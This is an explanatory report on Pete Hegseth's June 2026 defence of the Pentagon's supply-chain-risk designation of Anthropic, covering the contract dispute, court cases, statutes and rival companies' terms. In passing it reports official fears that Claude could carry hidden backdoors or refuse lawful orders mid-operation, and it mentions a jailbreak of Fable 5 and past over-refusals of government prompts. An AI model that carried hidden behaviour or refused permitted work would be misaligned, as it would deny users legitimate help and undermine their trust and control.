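# Pete Hegseth's June 2026 defence of the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

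## What did Hegseth say in June 2026, and about what?

On Saturday 13 June 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Defense Secretary, posted two sentences on the social network X about Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude family of AI models. He wrote that three months earlier his department had "kicked @AnthropicAI out of our building—forever." He added, "Every passing day proves why that was the right move." The wording comes from The Hill's *Hegseth, White House allies intensify attacks on Anthropic* (2026), published the next day. Hegseth gave no reasons or evidence in the post and named no event from those three months. The day before the post, Anthropic had cut off access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to comply with an export-control directive from the Trump administration.

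The statutory name of Hegseth's department is the Department of Defense, but since an executive order in September 2025 it has also called itself the Department of War. The newer name appears in Hegseth's posts and in the titles of the court cases. "The Pentagon", the name of its headquarters, also refers to the department.

Anthropic develops AI systems and argues publicly for AI safety, often through its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Its large language model, Claude, is a program that learns patterns from enormous amounts of text and can then write, analyse and, when connected to other software, carry out tasks by itself. Anthropic says its work on the government's classified networks began in June 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security users. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity abilities, and offered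 it to selected organisations, including some government agencies, for defensive security work.

The Pentagon had broken with Anthropic before Mythos appeared. Anthropic's contract terms barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. When the Pentagon demanded a right to "all lawful uses", Amodei refused to drop those restrictions, and Hegseth responded by designating the company a supply chain risk.

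Such a designation is an official finding that buying from a certain supplier could let someone spy on or sabotage government systems, and it allows the government to shut that supplier out. Congress wrote the military version of this power in 2010 with hostile outsiders in mind, describing the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions listed foreign intelligence services, terrorists "or other hostile elements". Anthropic called the step unprecedented and said the government had never before publicly applied it to an American company. A designation therefore goes well beyond a decision to buy elsewhere, which matters for interpreting the post.

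### Four claims in two sentences

Hegseth packed several assertions into very few words:

1. The Pentagon removed Anthropic about three months before 13 June.
2. The removal is permanent.
3. Removing the company was right.
4. Events since then prove that it was right.

The post was more accurate about the Pentagon's decision to remove Anthropic's products than about what was still on its computers. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told its components to take the products off all systems within 180 days, and 13 June was day 100. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials were still moving classified work to other companies' models in September.

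"Forever" matches Hegseth's first announcement, on 27 February, which ended with "This decision is final." His formal letter to Anthropic in March had no end date. Others in the government treated the matter as more open. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, his under secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." No deal followed. In September, after a court had ruled against the designation, Michael insisted that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. So the exclusion has lasted, but it has depended on continued litigation and on the people now in charge choosing to keep it.

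Whether the move was "right" depends on what Hegseth meant by "kicked out of our building". If he meant only that the Pentagon should stop using a supplier whose terms it disliked, hardly anybody disputed its freedom to do so. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the military switch to another company, and even the judge who blocked the ban in March stated that her order did not require the Pentagon to use Anthropic's products. The dispute was over the finding that Anthropic might be a route for sabotage, and over Hegseth's order that military contractors cut all commercial ties with it. Defending the Pentagon's choice to drop a supplier does not by itself justify either of those measures.

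The last claim is the most ambitious. "Every passing day" suggests a steady build-up of confirming evidence, but Hegseth left his readers to supply it. Most would have thought of the export-control directive. LaPresse (2026), an Italian news agency, presented the post as following the directive, which came on Friday. But according to Anthropic, as The Hill reported, the government acted because it had found a way to jailbreak Fable 5, that is, to get round the model's safeguards. A jailbreak is something a user does to a model, whereas the March designation rested on fear of what the supplier might do to its customer. The jailbreak could therefore support the designation only with some further argument, for instance that weak safeguards show a company to be careless or untrustworthy in general. Hegseth did not make that argument in the post.

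### The dispute in dates

Most of the dates below come from the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The dates for the Washington case come from Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a case summary with the court's docket.

- July 2025: the Pentagon awards Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.
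- 27 February 2026: President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announces the designation and the ban on contractors' dealings with the company.
- 3–5 March: Hegseth signs the designation, and the Pentagon sets its 180-day deadline for removal.
- 9 March: Anthropic sues in San Francisco and in Washington.
- 26 March: Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocks the February and March actions while the case continues.
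- 8 April: the federal appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend a parallel designation under a second law.
- 3 June: Hegseth turns down Anthropic's request for reconsideration.
- 12–13 June: Anthropic withdraws Fable 5 and Mythos 5; Hegseth posts on X.
- 27 August: Judge Lin rules for Anthropic on most of its claims.
- 25 September: the Washington appeals court upholds the designation by two votes to one.

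The last two entries are consistent because Hegseth had used two procurement laws, and each court reviewed the designation under a different one. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) noted that Anthropic was still fighting the other designation in Washington. When the appeals court ruled on that designation in September, Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) described the result as a victory for Trump and the Pentagon. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

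Because of the same split, one of the two designations was still in force on the day of the post. The Washington judges had declined to suspend it, while Judge Lin's injunction had suspended the other designation and the February announcements. Hegseth could therefore truthfully speak of an exclusion in effect, though a court had halted much of what he originally ordered.

### The decision of 3 June

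On 3 June, ten days before the post, Hegseth took a formal step with more legal weight when he refused Anthropic's request that the Pentagon reconsider the designation at issue in Washington. Around the time of the 19 May hearing, the appeals judges had raised the possibility that they would have to wait for the Pentagon's answer before ruling. Government lawyers told the court about the refusal on 4 June. They also urged the judges to decide the merits instead of dismissing the case as premature, according to MLex's *US DoD rejects reconsideration of Anthropic supply chain risk determination* (2026).

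*Hegseth doubles down on Anthropic's security risk designation* (2026) quotes Hegseth as citing "pre-deployment risks" in Anthropic's products, "the loss of trust" and other risk factors, which he said "were and remain sufficient to support the prior Determination." He also clarified that the designation did not rest on any power of Anthropic's to manipulate Claude in real time after the military had installed it. Anthropic had argued all along that it had no such power and that Hegseth had started from a misunderstanding.

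"Pre-deployment" here means before the Pentagon takes delivery. In principle, a company could train a model to have hidden behaviour that appears only later. That is a different worry from a remote switch. In his memorandum of 2 March, the Pentagon's main written justification, Michael warned both that the model might hold "hidden biases or backdoors" and that Anthropic could try to disable or alter it "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations."

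Hegseth's June account had some basis in the earlier reasoning, part of which concerned what might be in the model on arrival. But he dropped the more alarming part, the one easiest to picture as wartime sabotage. Anthropic went further in its July brief to the California court, arguing that the Pentagon had in effect abandoned its original justification, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US Defense Department's evolving justifications doom AI blacklisting* (2026). Judge Lin largely agreed in August, writing that the government had "backed away from the thrust" of its risk assessment.

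The change also made the designation harder to test. Engineers can check whether a company is able to reach into a deployed model, but loss of trust is a judgement by the person who has lost it. Almost any later friction can seem to confirm that judgement, so the claim that "every passing day" proves the decision right is easier to sustain than it would be on technical grounds. Still, when Hegseth wrote for the court, he presented the March grounds as sufficient at the time and did not rely on later events.

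Miller (2026) reported in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* that Anthropic accepted that the appeals court could still hear the case but complained that the government should have told it of the decision sooner. According to the docket, Anthropic filed a supplemental brief at 12:22 p.m. on 4 June, the government filed its own 22 minutes later, and by six o'clock Anthropic had sent the judges a letter about when it had received the decision. Two weeks later, Anthropic filed a protective petition, a second challenge aimed at the June decision in case the first did not cover it, according to Foretek (2026) in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*. The court joined the two cases on 24 June.

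### The filing of 8 June

The central issue in the California case was motive. Anthropic argued that Trump and Hegseth had punished it for speaking publicly about AI safety, which the First Amendment forbids. The Justice Department denied this in a filing to Judge Lin's court on Monday 8 June. In the same filing, the government acknowledged that federal agencies had moved to cut off Anthropic's products after the company resisted the Pentagon's demands, according to *Trump administration denies unlawful retaliation in Anthropic AI blacklisting* (Sloan, 2026).

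That acknowledgement is a smaller concession than it may seem, because both sides agreed on the sequence of events. The sequence fits both a customer leaving a supplier that refused its terms and an official taking revenge for criticism. The judge had to decide whether the government would have done the same things if Anthropic had refused quietly.

The Justice Department also made a procedural argument. Courts can generally review only a "final agency action", meaning a completed decision with legal consequences, and the government's lawyers maintained that Anthropic was not challenging one. The phrase has a specific legal meaning, so Hegseth's everyday use of "final" in February did not settle the point. But the argument was awkward to make in the same week that he told the public the company was out "forever".

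Anthropic replied on 10 June. *Anthropic Says Feds' Retaliation Efforts Are Evident* (Lyskawa, 2026) quotes its lawyers as writing that the administration had been "remarkably transparent" about its "campaign of retaliation". Three days later Hegseth published his post. When Judge Lin ruled in August, she treated the February posts by Trump and Hegseth as strong evidence of motive, which suggests that such public remarks weakened the Pentagon's legal position, even if they helped it politically.

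### How the post was received

News outlets treated the post as a new attack in an old dispute. The Hill wrote that Hegseth "took a shot at Anthropic" and grouped him with White House allies who were stepping up their criticism. LaPresse called the post a blunt assessment.

The exclusion had seemed less settled in May, when The Hill reported that the White House was warming to Anthropic while the Pentagon held firm, and that contractors did not know which of the two to follow. An industry source told the newspaper that most companies dependent on one model were waiting for clarity while preparing to replace Claude if they had to. Hegseth's promise of "forever" was useful to those companies for planning, even without reasons. It also mattered to Anthropic, which had confidentially filed on 1 June to sell shares to the public.

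By then, a large majority of those who had taken a formal position opposed Hegseth. In the Washington case, 149 former judges, several former service secretaries, technology trade associations, civil liberties groups and employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google had filed briefs supporting the company. The docket lists one outside brief for the Pentagon, from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute. The appeals court still sided with the Pentagon.

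## What did the Pentagon and Anthropic disagree about?

The Pentagon started using Claude under two restrictions that it later refused to accept. These were bans on mass surveillance and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks its targets with no person taking part. Both bans applied throughout, although Anthropic's usage policy, the terms its customers agree to, was looser for defence and intelligence agencies than for the public. By January 2026 military users could have Claude analyse foreign intelligence, support offensive cyber operations and help with some kinds of intelligence collection, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

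For a long time nobody at the Pentagon seems to have treated these terms as a danger. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and granted it a Top Secret facility clearance, which let it support classified projects. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, cleared Claude for the most sensitive kinds of unclassified data. Anthropic's agreement followed in July, and other AI companies signed agreements with the same $200 million ceiling, according to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026). Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the Washington case in April, quotes Pentagon officials who called Claude "far and away the best [AI] model".

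The government's lawyers have repeatedly cited one earlier problem, which occurred outside the military. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. Anthropic helped fix the problem, and Judge Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result.

### From GenAI.mil to the ultimatum

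In September 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for giving commercial AI models to its three million civilian and military staff. The Pentagon now asked Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". The blogger thezvi, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, called the clause "highly unusual language". Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, thought that a company selling AI to the military had to "let it do Department of War things" (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

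On 9 January 2026 Hegseth turned the demand into general policy. In a memorandum on AI strategy (Department of War, 2026), he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days (by 8 July). He also wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", with the newest ones in use within 30 days of their public release. After that, any exception Michael made for Anthropic would also have been an exception to a policy his boss had just signed.

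Early the same month, US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic employee then asked Palantir, a defence software company whose platform carried Claude, what part the model had played in the raid. Anthropic has called the question routine. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that a Palantir executive took it as disapproval and told the Pentagon. Michael said on a podcast in March that he had wondered what would happen in the next operation if "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened". *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) reports that Michael went to Hegseth, and that the Pentagon's leaders then realised how much they depended on one supplier.

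Before the break, Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use in question. The raid cannot have caused the original demand, which was about four months old by then, but it may explain why officials began to treat a slow contract negotiation as urgent.

Amodei and Michael argued and exchanged draft language by email from 4 December to 4 March. On 15 January Amodei explained his proposed guardrails in detail, writing that they were based on knowledge of how the models behave, "not second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. Judge Lin described the private talks as respectful, though The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) quotes some blunt passages. Michael called the guardrails "just not workable" and offered Anthropic "one more chance to align on core principles". Amodei complained that the Pentagon's draft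 seemed to "completely remove our redlines". Michael had a possible conflict of interest, since his financial disclosures show he held stock in Anthropic's competitor xAI.

On 24 February Amodei met Hegseth in Washington. By Anthropic's account, which the government has not disputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said he had many other suppliers, who had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners and from other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

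Amodei refused a day early, writing in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" to the request. Michael replied on X that Amodei was "a liar" with a "God complex", according to Fortune (2026). Even so, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in late March that many people at Anthropic or advising Amodei believed the two sides had been "within inches of a deal".

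### Essential and dangerous at once

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government make companies accept and prioritise orders for national defence. Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory", because one treats Anthropic as a security risk while the other treats Claude as essential to national security. Judge Lin made much the same point in August.

The Pentagon official who briefed Albergotti said the two threats went together. Hegseth would compel Anthropic to supply Claude and also label the company a risk. That account conflicts with a possible defence of Hegseth, that he was only offering alternatives and could threaten both without planning to do both.

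Michael's podcast remarks suggest a better answer, although he was explaining how the quarrel began, not defending the two threats. If the military relies on one company's model for classified work, the model is essential, and the company's power to withhold it is therefore a risk. This argument fits the everyday sense of "risk" much better than the legal sense, which concerns sabotage. An official who expected Anthropic to tamper with Claude would be unlikely to want to force it to keep delivering new versions. Besides, the obvious solution to dependence is a second supplier, and Michael was already looking for one. He said on the podcast that he had gone to OpenAI and wanted all the leading companies, "because I need redundancy".

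Albergotti had expected the Pentagon to compel Anthropic to comply, which would have let the company save face. He added that Anthropic might have contested whether the act covers software. Hegseth chose the designation instead, so no court had to decide that question.

### The Pentagon's argument

From the statements of Hegseth, Michael and other officials one can piece together an argument along these lines:

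1. The president and the officials he appoints decide which lawful military actions to take. Voters can hold them to account, and cannot do the same to a company's executives.
2. The law already limits those officials, whatever a contract adds to it.
3. A supplier's further limits amount to a veto, which is dangerous in combat because commanders cannot stop to ask permission.
4. Other suppliers offer capable models without such limits.
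5. The Pentagon should therefore buy AI only on terms that allow all lawful uses.

Amodei accepted most of the point about democracy. He wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he denied that declining to supply a product for some purpose is the same as making the military's decision. If Anthropic will not let Claude pilot an armed drone, the Pentagon can still build the drone with somebody else's software.

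That reply depends on the Pentagon having other suppliers, and at the start of 2026 it had almost none. As Ma notes, Claude had until recently been the only AI model authorised for classified settings. So the talk of a veto was most plausible in January and became less plausible with each new supplier the Pentagon signed. By late April, OpenAI, Google and xAI all had classified agreements.

Michael also objected to the model itself. Anthropic has published what it calls a constitution for Claude, setting out the values it tries to build in, and he accused the company of wanting to "impose on Americans their corporate laws". The "all lawful uses" clause would have governed what the Pentagon could ask Claude to do, but it would not have removed those values. A model's refusals come mostly from its training and the filters around it. If Michael was worried that Claude would refuse a request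 mid-operation, he needed a promise about how the model would behave as well as a change to the usage policy.

On whether the law was adequate, the official who spoke to Albergotti said that the Pentagon "has only given out lawful orders" and that the dispute had nothing to do with surveillance or autonomous weapons. If so, Anthropic's restrictions would have hindered the military little in practice, and the Pentagon was objecting to having them at all. As the official put it, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception."

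### Anthropic's argument

Amodei's case ran as follows:

1. Today's AI systems are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person.
2. Surveillance law did not foresee AI, and permits things that AI makes far more intrusive.
3. Some lawful uses are therefore unsafe, or threaten the freedoms the military exists to defend.
4. The company that trains and tests a model is well placed to know where it fails.
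5. A company may decline to supply its product for those uses, and a customer who dislikes that may go elsewhere.

The disagreement over weapons was limited to fully autonomous ones. Amodei called partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, "vital to the defense of democracy", and accepted that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. But he argued that current models could not operate them safely and that a mistake could kill American troops or civilians. He had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, and wrote that it had not accepted.

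One objection to the restriction is that it adds nothing, because the Pentagon tests weapons before using them and should notice if Claude is not reliable enough. Whether that testing is reassuring depends on how the Pentagon weighs the risks. In the January memorandum, Hegseth told his department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the work of making an AI system do what its makers and users intend. That instruction gave a supplier some reason to want its own limit in writing.

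On surveillance, Amodei gave the example of commercial data. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little by itself, and in the past few people would have had the time to combine millions of them, but an AI system can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life "automatically and at massive scale". A promise to stay within the law did not reassure him, because he was worried about surveillance that the law allows.

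The Pentagon's point about democracy is stronger on surveillance. Engineers at Anthropic know more than a general about when Claude makes mistakes, but they have no special standing to say that Congress has left privacy law too weak. Part of Amodei's answer was that purchases of this kind have drawn opposition from both parties in Congress. Anthropic also had a technical concern that Claude might collect "more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". Even so, the surveillance restriction was largely a political judgement by a private company, and people who support it should probably be willing to defend it as one.

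### The missile question

Suppose an air defence officer sees hypersonic missiles heading for the United States and wants an AI model to direct the interceptors because people are too slow. Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons might prohibit that. Michael put a very similar case to Amodei in early December 2025, and the two sides disagree about what Amodei said in reply.

People familiar with the administration's view told Albergotti that Amodei said the Pentagon should contact Anthropic during the attack to check. Michael gave a version of this in a sworn declaration in March. He stated that at a negotiating meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company "in real time" for an exception to one of its red lines. An Anthropic spokesman called the story "patently false" and said every draft the company proposed would have allowed missile defence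 and similar uses.

According to Michael, the officer would have to call Anthropic while the missiles were in the air. No commander could accept that. Anthropic's account is that lawyers would have dealt with the matter months earlier, so the officer could fire without calling.

The evidence does not settle which account is right. Albergotti published the story on 24 February, before the designation, so Michael did not invent it for the lawsuit. But Judge Lin found nothing in the record to show that Anthropic wanted any role in operations beyond its usage policy, and she read Michael's own declaration as describing an offer to permit exceptions. Both accounts could be partly true, since Amodei may have said something like "call us" about exceptions in general while the written drafts exempted missile defence in particular.

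Michael had a better point that does not depend on who remembers the meeting correctly. He told Amodei that the Pentagon recognises "no distinction" between defensive and offensive weapons, and an exemption for missile defence rests on that distinction. A written exemption covers only the cases its drafters thought of. If the officer wanted to hit the launch site before it fired again, and soldiers were standing next to it, it might be unclear whether the strike was still missile defence, and the exemption could fail when it was needed.

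The officer would then have to hold back, call Anthropic or break the contract. The officer could break it, because the restriction existed only on paper and Anthropic could not see how the military was using Claude. The consequences would have come later, in a legal dispute. "Veto" therefore seems too strong a word for what the usage policy gave Anthropic, although a commander might reasonably dislike having to breach a contract to do the right thing in an emergency. Amodei could add that unforeseen cases are where he would least trust a language model to decide whom to kill.

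### What OpenAI and Google accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic that his other suppliers had never raised the same concerns. OpenAI reached its agreement on 27 February, the day of the deadline. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists both of Anthropic's red lines as OpenAI's own and adds a third, against high-stakes automated decisions. Google extended an existing contract to classified networks in late April. The details of Google's terms come from press reports, including Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

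| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's contract | Google's contract, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Most government uses, under a usage policy | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | Google opposes them "without appropriate human oversight"; critics say the wording does not bind the Pentagon |
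| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | Google opposes domestic mass surveillance; critics make the same objection |
| Safety systems | No control after delivery | OpenAI runs and updates them | Google adjusts them at the government's request |

OpenAI's limit on weapons mostly follows existing rules, so it does not forbid a use where no law or policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to today's laws and policies, so later changes would not loosen it. In the published text, the weapons testing directive has a date, but the sentence about human control does not. The company puts more trust in the technical set-up. Its models run only in the cloud, and it argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. That seems right for a drone that has lost its radio link, but less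 certain for a weapon that stays connected.

The surveillance terms are more surprising. On 2 March, OpenAI and the Pentagon added language that rules out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including through "commercially acquired" personal information, which is Amodei's own example. OpenAI reports that the Pentagon already considered mass domestic surveillance illegal, so officials may have thought they were only restating the law. Still, they gave OpenAI written terms close to those they had called unworkable when Anthropic asked for them.

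OpenAI also kept "full discretion" over its safety systems, including classifiers, which are programs that check what users ask and what the model produces. These may be able to stop a request in the middle of an operation, which a usage policy cannot do. If Michael feared that a guardrail would activate during combat, OpenAI's arrangement should have troubled him at least as much as Anthropic's.

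Google's contract is closer to what Hegseth had asked for. The company has no veto over how the Pentagon uses its models, according to Android Authority's *Google is back in the defense business* (2026). Michael had said in March that he wanted to give every company "the same exact terms", but by April the terms differed. Google limits which projects it takes on instead. In February it left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware.

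### Whether a supplier should set limits at all

Some employees of the companies that signed the new contracts criticised them. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that Google was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer at OpenAI, resigned on 7 March. She said that AI matters for national security, but that surveillance without judicial oversight and killing without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got".

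The judges in the Washington case had to decide whether the designation was lawful, so the outside briefs don't necessarily show what their signatories thought of suppliers' limits. Anthropic's supporters included retired senior officers and former national security officials, according to Clearinghouse, while the Pentagon was supported by Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials. A retired general could consider the restrictions a nuisance and still think the designation was an abuse.

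Albergotti quotes a complaint from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that a defence secretary and the head of a start-up were settling the rules for military AI by "bilateral haggling" when Congress should be writing them. Lawfare agreed with the Pentagon that elected officials should decide, and with Anthropic that the present law is not enough.

Axios reported at the end of April that Congress was far from passing any limits on military AI, although committees in both chambers planned to take up the annual defence bill in the summer. One advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, wanted a "five-second rule" to give the person approving an AI weapon's action at least a few seconds to think, so that approval would not become automatic. Such a rule would also apply to the officer in Michael's example. A missile at five times the speed of sound travels roughly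 eight kilometres in five seconds, so Congress would face the same question about exceptions that Michael put to Amodei.

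## What did the orders of February and March 2026 forbid?

President Trump posted his order on Truth Social, his social network, at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic ran out. Hegseth posted his own order a little over an hour after Trump's. The two posts, the designations of 3 March and the removal order that followed overlapped but did not forbid the same things. A company that sold to the Pentagon could therefore find the same use of Claude forbidden under one order but not under another.

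### The two posts of 27 February

Trump directed "EVERY Federal Agency" to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology" and said the government "will not do business with them again!" The directive applied to agencies, not private companies. It took effect at once, though Trump gave "Agencies like the Department of War" six months to phase the products out. He warned Anthropic to be helpful during those months or face "major civil and criminal consequences".

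Trump cited no law, although Congress had created a procedure in 2018 for excluding a supplier from the whole government. Under that procedure, a council of agencies recommends the exclusion and gives the supplier confidential notice and 30 days to respond. The secretaries of homeland security and defense and the director of national intelligence can then each issue an exclusion order for the agencies in their charge. As of early April, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* (2026), the government had issued neither such an order nor general instructions for carrying out Trump's post. Agencies had to work out for themselves what the post required.

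In his own post, the Hegseth directive, Hegseth told the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a "Supply-Chain Risk to National Security". He also ordered that, effective immediately, no "contractor, supplier, or partner" of the US military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". He cited no law for this either, and made no exception for business unrelated to the military. Google, for example, sells AI to the Pentagon and, according to Anthropic, owns at least a tenth of Anthropic's stock. If the post is read literally, Google had to choose between selling to the Pentagon and doing any business with a company it partly owned.

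The ban also conflicted with Hegseth's plan for the transition. In his next sentence, he wrote that Anthropic would continue to serve the Pentagon for up to six months. But the military used Claude Gov through other companies' platforms, such as Palantir's. If those companies had immediately stopped dealing with Anthropic, the Pentagon could have lost access to Claude Gov.

### Two designations with one date

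On 4 March Anthropic received two letters from Hegseth, dated 3 March, that declared the company a supply chain risk under separate laws. On 5 March the Pentagon announced that it had informed Anthropic and that the designation was "effective immediately", the Associated Press reported (Toropin, 2026). Accounts of the dispute therefore give different dates for the designation.

One letter was based on Section 3252 of Title 10, the part of the US Code that covers the armed forces. Government lawyers said the letter excluded Anthropic, as a contractor or subcontractor, from "procurements involving national security systems". Such systems include those used for intelligence work and for commanding forces, as well as equipment that is part of a weapon.

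The other letter relied on Section 4713 of Title 41, which covers public contracts. In it, Hegseth took "all" the actions the law permits, in "all" the purchases it covers, against "all" of Anthropic's products and services. He also cancelled the company's July 2025 agreement.

The wording of Section 3252 below comes from the U.S. Code's *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*. The wording of Section 4713 comes from the U.S. Congress' *SECURE Technology Act* (2018), which created that section.

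| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | The secretaries of defense, the Army, the Navy and the Air Force | The head of any executive agency |
| Who must pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Conduct | To "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | To "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
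| Aim of the conduct | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the product or the information on it |
| What the law protects | National security systems | Information technology generally, including software and cloud services |
| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same findings, with a statement of their scope |
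| Steps before acting | Consult procurement or other relevant officials; notify Congress | Obtain a joint recommendation from the chief acquisition and information officers; give the supplier notice and 30 days to reply; notify Congress |
| Exception for urgency | None | Notice to the supplier and to Congress may come afterwards |
| Reviewing court | The law names none, so ordinary federal courts | Only the federal appeals court in Washington |

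Under Section 3252 the Pentagon had to show that Anthropic might count as "an adversary", a term the law does not define. Section 4713 does not require this, because it covers "any person", including a friendly American company. In its brief in the Washington case, Anthropic summarises the Section 4713 definition as a risk from "hostile actors", but the definition does not contain those words. Anthropic's reading has more support in the conduct the definition lists, since sabotage and malicious functions do suggest hostility. But "otherwise manipulate" may be broader. A supplier that secretly trained a model to refuse certain lawful orders would arguably be manipulating the product even if its motives were good.

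Both definitions concern what someone "may" do, so an official needs no proof of past sabotage. Neither mentions a supplier's contract terms, so in his memo of 2 March Michael had to argue for a connection between Anthropic's terms and sabotage.

Congress had recently made Section 3252 easier to use. Until December 2024, a secretary needed a joint recommendation from two senior Pentagon officials before using it, based on a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Congress replaced this with a duty to consult "procurement or other relevant officials". The Pentagon's regulations still contained the older procedure in March 2026, which later counted against Hegseth in the California court.

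Section 4713 normally lets a supplier reply before the decision. Hegseth invoked the exception for urgency, so Anthropic could respond only afterwards. It received his written determination under that law on 19 March, ten days after it sued. The exception required Hegseth to find that the national interest required immediate action, even though the Pentagon planned to keep using the product for months.

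Under the rules on jurisdiction, Anthropic had to challenge the Section 3252 designation in San Francisco and the Section 4713 designation in Washington, where a supplier has 60 days to file.

### The removal memorandum

Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, put the exclusion into practice with a memorandum to senior leaders. It was probably dated 6 March, the date given in Anthropic's brief and by CBS News and Reuters, which both saw the document. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* was the first report of the memo. The US District Court for the Northern District of California gives 5 March instead. The later date puts the end of the 180 days at 2 September.

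Besides the removal itself, Davies ordered every part of the Pentagon to strike Anthropic's products from its approved lists. Systems for nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defence were to come first. Contracting officers had 30 days to notify contractors, who then had to certify full compliance by day 180, according to Alper (2026), *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*.

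Only Davies could grant exemptions. She would consider them for "mission-critical activities" that directly supported national security operations and had "no viable alternative", and only if the unit submitted a plan for reducing the risk. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, told Reuters that he expected "a flurry of waiver requests". He said a contractor might struggle to certify that its software contained no open-source code from Anthropic.

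Davies included every office network in the memo, but Section 3252 protects only national security systems. For the other systems, the Pentagon could rely on Section 4713 or on its right to decide what runs on its own computers.

That distinction became important on 2 April, when Judge Lin's injunction suspended the Section 3252 designation but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers. Davies's second memo, dated the same day, matched the first almost word for word but no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk", according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). The injunction probably prompted the change, though the Pentagon did not answer the outlet's questions.

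Davies also restarted the 180-day period, which moved the deadline to 29 September. Hegseth wrote his June post 108 days before the new deadline.

### Why the commercial ban went further than either law

Sections 3252 and 4713 let officials reject a bidder that fails a supply chain requirement, or tell a contractor to leave a particular company out of a subcontract. Section 4713 also lets them find that a supplier is not "responsible", which makes it ineligible for contracts. Officials may take these steps only during a purchase that the law covers, generally one whose contract terms or selection criteria include supply chain risk.

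The government can therefore control what goes into something it is paying for, but neither law gives it power over the software a contractor uses for other customers. By using the phrase "any commercial activity", Hegseth tried to regulate the contractor itself, including dealings in which the Pentagon was neither buyer nor user.

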